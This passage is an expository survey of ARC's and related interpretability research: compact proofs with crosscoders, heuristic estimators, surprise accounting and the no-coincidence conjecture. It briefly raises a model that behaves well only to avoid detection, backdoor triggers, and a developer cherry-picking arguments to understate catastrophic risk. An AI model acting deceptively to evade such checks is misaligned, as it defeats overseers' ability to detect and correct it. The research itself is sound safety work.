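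Writing a separate proof by hand for each network would be impractical even without noise. Gross's plan to automate this uses a crosscoder, a tool that represents a network's activations at several layers as a combination of a few features from one large dictionary. If the features described the activations perfectly, a proof could derive the network's output directly from them and skip the layers in between. Because the description is imperfect, the proof must also bound how far the real activations can be from it.

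*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) works this out for a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The bound on the error at each layer is

error at layer l ≤ K × (error at layer l − 1) + new error at layer l

where K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. Real differences seldom grow that much, but the proof has to assume that they do. If K were 5 at every layer, an initial error of 0.01 would become nearly 100,000 after ten layers. The resulting bounds are vacuous for the whole model, and the paper obtains informative ones only within a single MLP layer. Gross and colleagues' slides list this exponential growth with depth as an open problem of its own.

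The new error at each layer comes partly from interactions between features. To keep the proof short, the paper considers only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for only about 30% of the total activity that reaches a neuron. Adding a penalty during the crosscoder's training raised this to 60%, and the crosscoder reconstructed the activations almost as well. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron then preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovers, compared with 10% without the penalty. The penalty reduces one of the error terms but does not change the factor K.

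Other researchers try to prove less than a bound on average performance. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the activations of one layer as a crosscoder rewrites those of several. They certify a limit on how far the rewritten activations can be from the real ones across a region around a given sentence, chosen to include versions with synonyms swapped in. They do this for GPT-2 and several newer models, but one layer at a time, because their verifier can't yet follow the region through a whole model. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly certify properties of attention in a bounded neighborhood of one input. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) makes exact, machine-checked claims about small circuits on declared sets of inputs, and does not aim to cover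 whole language models. In August 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* still described compact proofs and related methods as limited to small models.

Ladner and Althoff also separate looseness in the bound from real error. For each certified maximum error, they search for inputs that make the autoencoder's error as large as possible. The true worst case lies between the largest error they find and the certified maximum. In GPT-2 both figures rise in later layers, so the autoencoders there are less faithful, and the higher certified maximum isn't due only to a looser bound. Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder with the verifier's bound in the loss cut the certified maximum by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20 throughout the region, perhaps because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to synonyms. They changed the explanation but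 not GPT-2, so their result doesn't test Gross's proposal to train the noise out of the network.

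## Heuristic explanations and the presumption of independence

A compact proof must allow for the possibility that all the leftover terms in a network push the output away from the right answer, because nobody has a short argument that they don't. Mathematicians face the same obstacle in much older problems. When they can't prove that a pattern is absent, they often make an estimate that assumes it is, and revise the estimate if they find the pattern. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, asked whether this practice could have rules as exact as the rules of proof. ARC hopes to apply such rules to neural networks.

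### Estimates about whole numbers

Twin primes are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but we can estimate how many there should be. A random whole number below a large N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If whether x is prime were independent of whether x + 2 is prime, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs below N, which grows without limit as N grows.

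Multiplying the two probabilities is the only step here that isn't ordinary deduction. It relies on the presumption of independence, the rule of treating two quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. This means estimating P(A and B) as P(A) × P(B) for two events, and E[XY] as E[X] × E[Y] for two numerical quantities. Christiano and colleagues credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the rule in 2012, and they aim to make it precise enough for a program to apply.

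The same reasoning also predicts infinitely many primes x for which x + 1 is prime. That is false, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. For twin primes, accounting for evenness raises the estimate instead, because if x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections of this kind, including this one, together raise the estimate by about 30%.

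Estimates like these are defeasible, which means that a further argument can overturn them, while nothing can overturn a valid proof. The estimate for x and x + 1 was wrong even though it came with a probability of 1. That probability covered only the randomness in how primes are distributed, not the chance that someone would notice a connection between the two numbers.

Christiano and colleagues give a less obvious case. By a similar argument, a³ + b³ = c³ should almost certainly have solutions in positive whole numbers, about three of them with a and b up to a million. It has none. Every large solution would have to come from a smaller one through a particular formula, so if there are no small solutions, there can't be any. This argument lowers the estimated probability of a solution from 1 to 0. The heuristic did better on a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴. Euler conjectured in 1769 that this equation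 has no solutions, but the presumption of independence predicts infinitely many, spaced very far apart, and mathematicians found some in 1988. The smallest is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

To see how widely the method applies, the researchers sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They judged their own arguments without a formal rule, so the figure shows how often such arguments are available but is little evidence of how often they are right.

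### The heuristic estimator

A proof verifier is a program that takes a statement and a purported proof and reports whether the proof establishes the statement, refutes it or does neither. Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator by analogy. It is an efficient program that takes a formally defined quantity X and a list of arguments, and returns a number:

Ẽ(X, π₁, π₂, …, πₙ)

Each π is an argument in some formal language. The estimator returns a best guess even when given no arguments, whereas a verifier cannot establish anything without a proof. The estimator accepts several arguments because none of them settles the question alone. If Alice gives a reason to think X is large and Bob gives a reason to think it is small, the estimator has to combine the two.

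X isn't random, since the accuracy of a particular network on particular inputs is a definite number. The estimate only reflects how much of the relevant computation someone has done. The estimator doesn't look for arguments, so its output is only as good as the arguments it receives.

By this definition, running a network on random inputs and averaging the results would also count as a heuristic estimator. Christiano and colleagues want a narrower kind, which reasons from the definition of X forward to its value. Suppose X is a sum of 1,000 terms, each with a default estimate of 0, and 50 randomly chosen terms all turn out to equal 7. Sampling suggests a total of about 7,000. The narrower kind of estimator gives 350, the sum of the computed terms, and goes higher only if an argument shows why the other terms should also be 7. This is much less convenient when samples are informative. But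 telling an event with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one with probability 2⁻⁵¹² by sampling would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples, while an argument about the structure of the computation can sometimes do it quickly.

### One shared input

A small example shows how an argument changes an estimate. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Let A be "x₁ OR x₂" and B be "x₁ OR x₃". Each is true unless both of its inputs are 0, so each has probability 3/4. Suppose we want to estimate the probability that A and B are both true.

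With no further argument, the presumption of independence gives 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16. Then someone points out that A and B both read x₁. When x₁ is 1, A and B are both certain. When x₁ is 0, each has probability 1/2. Relative to their average of 3/4, both probabilities are therefore 1/4 too high or 1/4 too low at the same time, and the product of the two deviations is 1/16 either way. This is the covariance of A and B, the amount by which the average of their product exceeds the product of their averages. The estimate becomes

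P(A and B) = 9/16 + 1/16 = 5/8

which is exactly right. A and B are both true whenever x₁ is 1, which happens half the time, and also when x₁ is 0 and the other two bits are 1, which adds an eighth. Nothing else connects A with B, so no further argument can move the estimate.

The revision still presumed that A and B were independent once the value of x₁ was fixed, which Tao calls the advanced form of the heuristic. Ignoring shared inputs can cause a much larger error than it did here. In a three-input circuit from Christiano and colleagues, treating all the gates as independent gives a probability of 30/64 that the output is 1. The true probability is 2/8, and the estimate is wrong because the two gates that feed the final one share an input.

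### Propagating means, covariances and cumulants

Neurons in the same layer of a neural network typically all take the same activations as input. Christiano and colleagues describe a family of estimators that go through a computation step by step, keeping a summary of the values' average behavior. They define these estimators for circuits that add and multiply numbers, with independent inputs that follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The same idea applies to the layers of a network.

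The simplest version is mean propagation, which carries only the average of each value. It adds the averages for a sum, which is always correct, and multiplies them for a product, which presumes that the factors are independent. Take (z₁ + z₂) × (1 + z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The first factor averages 0 and the second averages 1, so mean propagation gives 0. The true average is 1, because both factors contain z₂.

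Covariance propagation also tracks the covariance of each pair of values. In the example, the two factors have a covariance of 1, and adding it gives the right answer. A network layer multiplies activations by weights and adds up the results, and for this step both the means and the covariances come out exactly. The nonlinear step that follows requires an assumption. Many networks use a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. For an input with mean 0 and variance 1, mean propagation estimates an average output of 0, while presuming that the input is normally distributed gives about 0.40. The normal distribution is the natural default because it adds the least information to the given means and covariances.

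Three quantities can be related even when no two of them are. If two fair coins are each scored +1 or −1, and a third number is the product of the two scores, then any two of the three numbers are independent, but the product of all three is always 1. The cumulant of a group of quantities measures the part of their joint behavior that smaller subgroups don't account for. For a single quantity it is the mean, and for a pair it is the covariance. For three quantities, it is what remains of E[XYZ] after subtracting the contributions of the means and covariances. The three numbers in the coin example have means and covariances of 0, so their third cumulant is 1.

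Cumulant propagation carries cumulants up to a chosen order through the computation and presumes that all higher-order cumulants are zero. This extends the presumption of independence from pairs of variables to larger groups, since a group's cumulant is zero if some of its variables are independent of the rest. Presuming zero cumulants also explains the choice of the normal distribution, for which all cumulants above the second order are zero.

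Tracking every cumulant soon takes a lot of computation. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 500,000 variances and covariances and about 167 million third cumulants. Christiano and colleagues therefore define an argument as a list of groups of values whose cumulants are worth tracking, and the estimator sets all other cumulants to zero. Combining two arguments means merging their lists.

The researchers found that covariances gave much more reliable estimates than means alone on small random circuits and shallow networks, and that higher cumulants improved the estimates further, but they published no measurements in 2022. They also point out that it is easy to construct a circuit on which the method does worse than no estimate. ARC returned to the question in 2026 with results for random networks, which a later section covers.

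### What an estimator should satisfy

A mathematician can check a proof system against known requirements, above all that it never proves a falsehood. An estimator may be wrong, so Christiano and colleagues list properties that it should have whether or not its guesses are accurate:

- **Constants.** The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- **Linearity.** The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
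- **Respect for proofs.** Anyone who has a proof that X ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X from being negative, whatever other arguments are on the list.
- **Irrelevant arguments.** An argument with no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X unchanged.
- **Order and repetition.** Reordering the arguments or repeating one of them changes nothing.
- **Presumption of independence.** If no argument connects X with Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

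The requirements about irrelevance and independence are informal, because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is relevant to a quantity or connects two quantities.

Linearity excludes some plausible estimators. One returns the midpoint between the lowest and highest values that anyone has proved possible. Let A and B be two bits so complicated that nobody can prove anything about them. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so linearity requires the four estimates to add up to 1. The midpoint estimator gives 1/2 for each, for a total of 2. Presuming that A and B are independent and unbiased gives 1/4 for each, which adds up to 1.

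Cumulant propagation has all of these properties except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and an argument points out that X and Y have a covariance of 0.9, as do Y and Z. Nobody has computed the covariance of X and Z, so the method sets it to 0. The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² then comes out as

1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2

although a square can't be negative. The problem is that two quantities so closely tied to Y are very unlikely to be unrelated to each other. A better default for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives 0.42.

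For covariances, the researchers can fix the negative estimates with moderately more computation. For higher cumulants, they know of no fix that avoids an exponential slowdown. Rounding negative estimates up to 0 would discard everything the arguments had contributed, and it could also break linearity. The defect matters for safety because the method also produces probabilities below 0 or above 1 for some circuits, and no one can use such a number to estimate how often a model will fail. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

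### Errors that nobody should be able to predict

Two years later, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposed a further requirement, that an estimator's errors should not be predictable from its own output. The idea comes from the law of iterated expectations in probability theory, under which the average of what a person will expect after learning more equals what they expect now. For example, someone who expects to raise their estimate tomorrow should raise it today.

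Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without any computation, each digit should average 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. The next digit is a 4, which brings it back to 90, and after all twenty digits the estimate is 78, the true sum. The new requirement applies before anyone works out a digit. At that point, the best guess about what the estimate will be after the first proof should be 90, since there is no reason to expect the digit to be high or low. In symbols, if the list Π′ is part of a longer list Π, then

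Ẽ(Ẽ(Y, Π), Π′) = Ẽ(Y, Π′)

The researchers call this iterated estimation. They also propose error orthogonality, which requires the error in the estimate of Y to be uncorrelated with the estimate of any other quantity X made from the same arguments or fewer. If the two were correlated, adding some multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y, and the estimator should already include that correction.

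Both conditions are about an estimator's estimate of its own output, which makes them hard to use. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation with a special rule that recognizes expressions of this form and returns the required value, without otherwise improving the estimator. The conditions also don't determine the right answer for any simple input, so they give little help in designing an estimator.

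Christiano and colleagues therefore tried judging the estimator by its actual errors instead of its own estimates of them. They required the errors to average zero over a fixed distribution of problems and to be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. They tested this criterion on two quantities that are hard to compute.

The first test was the average product of n normally distributed quantities with mean 0. The exact answer is a sum over every way of dividing the n quantities into pairs. Four quantities can be paired in three ways, and twenty in more than 654 million. An argument can efficiently add up a large, regular subset of these terms. But finding the best weighted combination of two such arguments requires knowing how many terms they share, and the researchers proved that computing this is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. They conjecture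 that no other efficient way of combining the arguments meets the condition exactly. They found an efficient way to combine arguments approximately, provided the arguments are not nearly redundant.

The other test was the permanent of a square table of numbers. The permanent is the sum, over every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, of the product of the chosen entries. Presuming independence in different ways gives estimates based on the row sums, the column sums or the total of the table. The weighted combination of these that has the required accuracy gives a negative estimate for some tables whose entries are all positive. A natural combination based on multiplication avoids this but doesn't have the required accuracy.

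The researchers concluded that this approach is unlikely to succeed and left open whether any formal version of their principle agrees with intuition. The theory therefore has clear requirements for an estimator but no estimator that meets them. This is a serious gap, but people can still make heuristic estimates of particular networks.

### An estimate for the four-number network

In June 2024, ARC published a draft by Gabriel Wu that gives one such estimate for the model Gross and colleagues had studied. The draft roughly follows the analysis in the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them.

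In the earlier example, the explained part of a network puts the right answer 5 points ahead on a group of inputs. If a proof can only show that the unexplained part changes this lead by at most 6 points, it must count all of these inputs as wrong. A heuristic estimate could instead use the typical size of the change and presume that the changes are normally distributed. If they average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, the estimate is that the lead disappears on about 0.6% of the inputs, and the rest count as right.

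ARC's post doesn't report how much closer these estimates come to the true accuracy than the proved bounds do. Closeness is a weak test for a network this accurate, since someone who assumed that it always picks the largest number would guess 100% and be off by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A network that doesn't work as its explanation describes would be a harder test. A proof would give a low bound, which is at least a sign that something may be missing. A heuristic estimate is made on the presumption that nothing is missing until someone points it out, so it could be high when the true accuracy is low. ARC therefore doesn't judge an explanation only by how close its estimate is, and has proposed scoring explanations in bits, as the next section explains.

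The four-number network is also unusually convenient because its inputs are random numbers from an exactly defined distribution. A language model's inputs are texts, and no formula gives the means and covariances of the words in them. ARC notes in an overview of its research that some weights may have no explanation except that training tuned them to match an average in the data. Even a system with exact rules can produce such averages, like the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess. ARC considers it an open problem how a heuristic explanation should treat such averages.

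### Selecting which arguments to include

A valid argument can make a heuristic estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the default estimate of their sum is 0. Someone proves that A is +1, which raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the estimate is now further from it. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues did not require that each new argument improve the estimate, because they expected even an ideal estimator to fail this requirement.

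Occasional bad luck is tolerable, but someone can also choose arguments to mislead. For example, suppose a sum has 10,000 terms, half of them +1 and half −1, so the total is 0. Presenting the values of 100 randomly chosen terms will usually move the estimate by 10 or so, but presenting only the positive terms can raise it to 5,000, even though every value presented is correct. Nobody can mislead in this way with proofs, because a proved bound holds regardless of who chose it or why.

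A developer could bias a safety estimate in the same way. Suppose an output is catastrophic when the sum of many neurons' signals exceeds 40, and that the sum is normally distributed with mean 0. If the neurons are independent and the variance of the sum is 100, the threshold is 4 standard deviations above the mean, and the estimated risk is about 1 in 32,000. If the developer then points out some negative covariances that lower the variance to 64, the threshold is 5 standard deviations above the mean, and the estimate drops to about 1 in 3.5 million. But if the network also has positive covariances that raise the variance to 256, the real risk is about 1 in 160. The negative covariances were real, but leaving out the positive ones made the estimate more than 20,000 times too low.

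Christiano and colleagues show that letting an opponent argue the other side can fail to fix this problem if one side's arguments are more efficient. Suppose a sum has 1,000 terms equal to +2 and 2,000 equal to −1, so the total is 0. If two debaters take turns presenting one term each, the estimate is +1,000 after 1,000 turns apiece. It returns to 0 only after the second debater has presented the remaining terms. In the researchers' own example, an infinite sum, the estimate grows forever although the true total is finite. Proving limits on a quantity doesn't solve the problem either. The researchers construct one that must lie between −1 and 1, but someone can keep pushing its estimate from one end to the other and back, however many arguments the estimator has already received.

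To correct for selection, an estimator would need to know how the arguments were chosen. If an argument is the strongest that a determined advocate could find for a high value, the lack of a stronger one is evidence for a lower value. But a heuristic estimator, as defined, receives the arguments without this information. Christiano and colleagues consider the estimates reasonable when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments, and they think the worst failures are confined to "poorly behaved" quantities. They admit that if cherry-picking could prevent convergence for quantities in general, it would call the whole project into question.

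ARC lists cherry-picking among its unsolved subproblems, because the way researchers find an explanation must not systematically bias the estimate, even unintentionally. ARC plans to find explanations by automated search. Because explaining everything a model does will probably be too hard, it wants the search to focus on behaviors that could be catastrophic. The search must therefore concentrate on whatever affects the estimated risk, without favoring arguments that lower it.

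## Surprise accounting and when an explanation is complete

An explanation can bring an estimate close to the truth just by containing enough adjustable details. ARC's scoring method, surprise accounting, therefore penalizes an explanation for its details as well as for what it leaves unexplained.

### A score in bits

An event that had probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. A fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit, ten heads in a row carry 10, and a certainty carries none. ARC scores an explanation with the formula

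total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behavior given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation counts the things in it that worked out for no apparent reason, or in other words its free parameters. For example, stating that a gate in a circuit is an OR adds 1 bit if the gate could just as easily have been an AND. The other term measures how unlikely the behavior still is for someone who accepts the explanation. An explanation is better when the sum of the two terms is lower.

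The two terms in surprise accounting correspond to the length and tightness of a proof. The terms can be added because they share a unit, but there is no set rate for trading proof length against tightness. For example, the cubic proof for the four-number network is tighter than the sub-cubic proofs but longer, so neither kind is better overall.

Statisticians use a similar sum, the Bayesian information criterion, to choose between models of the same data. For a model with k adjustable parameters and n data points, half the criterion, converted to bits, is (k/2) log₂ n + log₂(1/L), where L is the probability of the data under the fitted model. With 256 data points, an extra parameter lowers the total only if it reduces log₂(1/L) by more than 4 bits.

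### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. Its two halves both read the same eight inputs. In each half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two gates combine those results, and one gate combines the two that remain. A final gate joins the halves. Any value may pass through a NOT on its way into a gate. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE on all 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs.

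With no explanation, each output could as easily have been FALSE, so each TRUE adds 1 bit of surprise and the total is 256 bits. A brute-force proof would also check 256 cases.

The simplest explanation is that the final gate is an OR. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so each TRUE now has probability 3/4 and contributes 0.415 bits of surprise. The explanation takes 1 bit to specify and leaves 106.25 bits of surprise, for a total of 107.25.

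The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each value that enters a gate in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. At the inputs, exactly one value in each pair passes through a NOT gate. At every later layer, either both do or neither does. There are 15 pairs (eight at the inputs, then four, two and one), so this pattern contributes 15 bits of surprise.

We can measure what the pattern explains by scoring each pair +1 when its two values agree and −1 when they differ, then averaging over the inputs. At the first layer the values always differ, so the average is −1. At the next layer, if one of two corresponding gates is an AND and the other is an OR, their outputs always differ, which again averages −1. If both gates are the same kind, their outputs agree exactly half the time, which averages 0. The explanation hasn't yet specified the gates, so we estimate the average as −0.5, halfway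 between the two. The estimate halves again at each layer and reaches −0.125 at the final OR. The two halves are then FALSE together on 0.25 × 0.875 = 21.9% of inputs instead of 25%, and the chance of TRUE rises to 78.1%. This leaves 91.17 bits of surprise, for a total of 107.17 bits.

Describing the pattern took 15 bits and reduced the remaining surprise by 15.08 bits, so it was barely worth pointing out by itself. But the last step depends on it. In that step, we note that the bottom half has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and vice versa. This takes 7 bits, one for each pair of gates, and accounts for all the remaining surprise.

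| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| And the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| And the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The 23-bit explanation is also a proof. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (a AND b) is the same as (NOT a) OR (NOT b). The bottom half receives the negation of every input and has the opposite gate in every position, so each of its gates outputs the negation of its counterpart. The final gate therefore computes "X OR NOT X", which is always TRUE. None of these steps assumes independence. The mistaken estimate for consecutive primes did, so it was not a proof even though it also gave a probability of 1. The 107-bit explanations also assume independence, because they treat whatever they don't mention as random.

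### When to stop looking

To judge whether more structure would lower the 23-bit total, ARC proposes comparing the total with the amount of optimization that went into producing the behavior. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

The circuit's designer at ARC chose the top half at random, copied and negated it to make the bottom half, and joined the two with an OR. A random circuit of this shape would have to match this design on 23 binary choices: seven for gates in the bottom half, fourteen for whether to place a NOT at each possible position within that half, one for the pair of positions before the final gate, and one for the final gate itself. About one random circuit in 2²³, or 8.4 million, has this structure, so the optimization matches the total surprise.

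ARC allows that the construction might be redundant by accident, and it is. De Morgan's laws let us move all the NOTs back to the inputs, exchanging AND and OR where necessary. The circuit then always outputs TRUE if the final gate is an OR, each input enters one half as itself and the other half negated, and no two corresponding gates are both ANDs, because at least one of every two corresponding values is then TRUE at every layer. These three conditions contribute 1 bit, 8 bits and 7 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.9 bits, for a total surprise of about 12 bits. The designer put in 23 bits of optimization, but the behavior needed only about half of that. A match between total surprise and optimization is therefore a good sign that an explanation is complete, but the explanation can still miss a better one if some of the optimization had nothing to do with the behavior.

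A complete explanation may also leave most of the surprise in place. If the circuit had computed a cryptographic hash function, ARC would expect no explanation to do better than treating the output as random.

The same rule determines whether a lookup table can explain a network that has memorized facts. For the circuit, a table of all 256 outputs would take 256 bits and leave no surprise, which is no better than having no explanation. The table is a bad explanation here only because others use far fewer bits in total. If a network has memorized a thousand unrelated answers, no explanation uses fewer bits than the table, so the table is good enough. Many cases lie in between. Suppose a network has learned whether each of a thousand nouns forms its plural regularly, and 30 don't. A table of yes-or-no answers takes 1,000 bits, while the rule "regular, except for these 30" takes about 190, nearly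 all of them for the list of exceptions.

A network's designer doesn't choose its weights individually, and nobody knows exactly how much optimization training applies. ARC proposed starting with a generic explanation that has free parameters and adjusting them to minimize total surprise, using gradient descent, which also trains the network. It expects to do this during the network's training, because the finished weights may not reveal how training selected them. ARC's example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behavior.

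Counting bits alone may be the wrong way to measure an explanation of a trained network, because it ignores computation. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, without outside data, so in principle a very short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed specifies the whole network. But using that program as an explanation would mean repeating the training. In 2026 ARC suggested that the right explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last and faster to run, though it described such ideas as half-baked.

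### The no-coincidence principle

The stopping rule works only if surprising behavior has a structure that an explanation can describe. If some networks behaved in very unlikely ways for no reason, their total surprise would stay high however long the search went on, and researchers couldn't tell whether they had missed an explanation or none existed.

ARC takes the needed assumption from Timothy Gowers, who proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, there should be an explanation that makes this unsurprising, even if it isn't a proof. A real example is Chebyshev's bias. Primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave 1. Mathematicians understand heuristically why this happens, but they can prove it only by assuming strong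 forms of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture.

The principle needs a definition of "outrageous", because anyone who looks at enough statements will find some unlikely ones that are true. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, proposes weighing a statement's improbability against the number of bits needed to specify it. Ten bits can specify about a thousand statements, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, around ten of them will be true by luck and need no explanation.

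### A conjecture that could be false

The principle is hard to argue about because it is so informal, so Eric Neyman stated a version of it as a precise conjecture in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate, and so the whole circuit, maps different inputs to different outputs. The circuit C has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The unlikely property, P(C), is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

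Suppose n is 10. About a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random function, each of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we should expect about 1,024 such cases. The probability of seeing none is roughly e^(−1,024), so that result would carry nearly 1,500 bits of surprise. For general n, the probability is about e^(−2ⁿ).

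Some circuits have the property anyway. A circuit that negates every bit turns ten zeros at the end into ten ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some such structure and that a short text can convey it. More exactly, there is an efficient program V, a verifier, that takes a circuit and a text π, such that:

- for every circuit with the property, V accepts some π whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit;
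- for 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no π at all.

The 99% separates this from a conjecture about proofs. With 100%, the statement would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that even claims that no solution exists always have short proofs, and most computer scientists doubt that. The weaker version lets the verifier accept some circuits that lack the property. If a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest, the same kind of calculation gives it about a 1/e, or 37%, chance of having the property. Some of these circuits have it by chance, and the verifier must accept them too. Pointing out the unchanged bits therefore has to be enough for the verifier to accept, even though most circuits with this structure lack the property.

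Neyman arrived at reversible circuits after simpler versions of the conjecture failed. One was about ordinary circuits that always output 1. But many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always compute a constant, so always outputting 1 isn't surprising, and a verifier could also do well by running the circuit on a few inputs. Another version was about circuits with more input than output bits that never output all zeros. Sampling doesn't work there, because an all-zeros output may be too rare to find, but this version still relied on random circuits behaving like random functions, which they don't.

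The evidence for the conjecture is thin. Neyman reports that small reversible circuits ARC generated to have the property had very obvious structure that explained it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones, so the weakened form is a more ambitious claim than it looks. Neyman writes that if the conjecture is false, ARC might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. He says it could be false for a reason unrelated to explanation, but thinks it is more likely to be true than false for unsatisfying reasons.

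### Random networks as a baseline

A version of the no-coincidence conjecture for neural networks needs random networks that behave like random functions, or the probabilities will be wrong. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out when networks with random weights and very wide layers behave this way. They compared a network's values on two different inputs. In this setting a single number, the correlation, describes how similar the values are, and each layer changes it by a fixed rule.

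The result depends on the activation function σ, the nonlinear step in each layer. If two inputs have a correlation of 0 at one layer, their correlation at the next is

(average of σ)² / (average of σ²)

with both averages taken over a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For ReLU, the common function that replaces negative numbers with 0, this is 1/π, or about 0.32. Unrelated inputs therefore become related, and more so at each layer, until a deep network treats all inputs almost alike. For a function whose average is 0, such as tanh, correlations shrink toward 0 and the outputs become nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that, among nonlinear functions, this happens exactly when the average is 0. Subtracting about 0.40 from ReLU is enough to achieve it.

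This matters for any surprise calculation. If a deep random ReLU network gives nearly the same output on a million inputs, that shows nothing special about its weights, just as constant outputs showed nothing special about Neyman's ordinary circuits.

Dunbar and Aaronson then state a conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. It concerns networks for which none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of +1s and −1s gives an output whose entries are all negative. As stated, this property isn't rare. Each input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of an all-negative output, so the expected number of such outputs is exactly 1. If outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of networks have none, so no verifier could accept all of those networks and reject 99% of random ones. An easy fix is to require only the first half of the entries to be negative. The expected number of such outputs would then be 2^(n/2),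 and having none would be extremely unlikely.

Two other limits are harder to remove. Dunbar and Aaronson show only that the dependence between outputs shrinks polynomially with the network's size, whereas for reversible circuits it is exponentially small. Networks might have to be exponentially wide to match that. The theorem also covers only random weights and relies on an approximation that ignores some effects of finite width. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

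### Facts that come from data

A language model completes "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appeared together in its training text. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, uses this example in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* (2025). The full reason the words appear together involves American political history, none of which is in the network. ARC calls a fact like this, which a network simply picks up from its data, an empirical regularity.

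In surprise accounting, listing one fact about the training data in a lookup table adds little to the total surprise. It is hard to say what else the table may contain. If an explanation could list "the model behaves well when asked to" as one more fact about the training data, it would be useless for detecting a model that behaves well only to avoid detection. Matolcsi also describes the opposite danger, that a search for better explanations might look for structure the model doesn't contain. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without any theory that connects them. Because gravity would explain both, the search might spend its computation rediscovering Newton's theory and never get to the parts of the model that could hide deception. He considered this the problem on which ARC's project was most likely to fail.

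At the time, ARC was prepared to count some logical facts as regularities, including the value of a chess queen. A researcher who has since returned to ARC wrote in a 2026 comment under Matolcsi's post that ARC no longer does this. It now requires an explanation for everything in a system defined entirely by computation. For example, an estimator should be able to predict from the program and the network's weights how much a chess-playing network's chances of winning drop when it loses its queen. Only facts about data from an unknown source count as empirical.

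The researcher guards against abuse by preferring simple facts. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model's parameters. "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so an explanation that assumed it would incur a large penalty. The argument fits surprise accounting well, but it is untested, since ARC has set the matter aside until it can explain networks in purely computational settings. ARC also argues that measuring the data is safe but measuring the model isn't, because training has optimized the model to look good to people and nobody has optimized nature to do so. This is less convincing for text, which people often write to look good to others.

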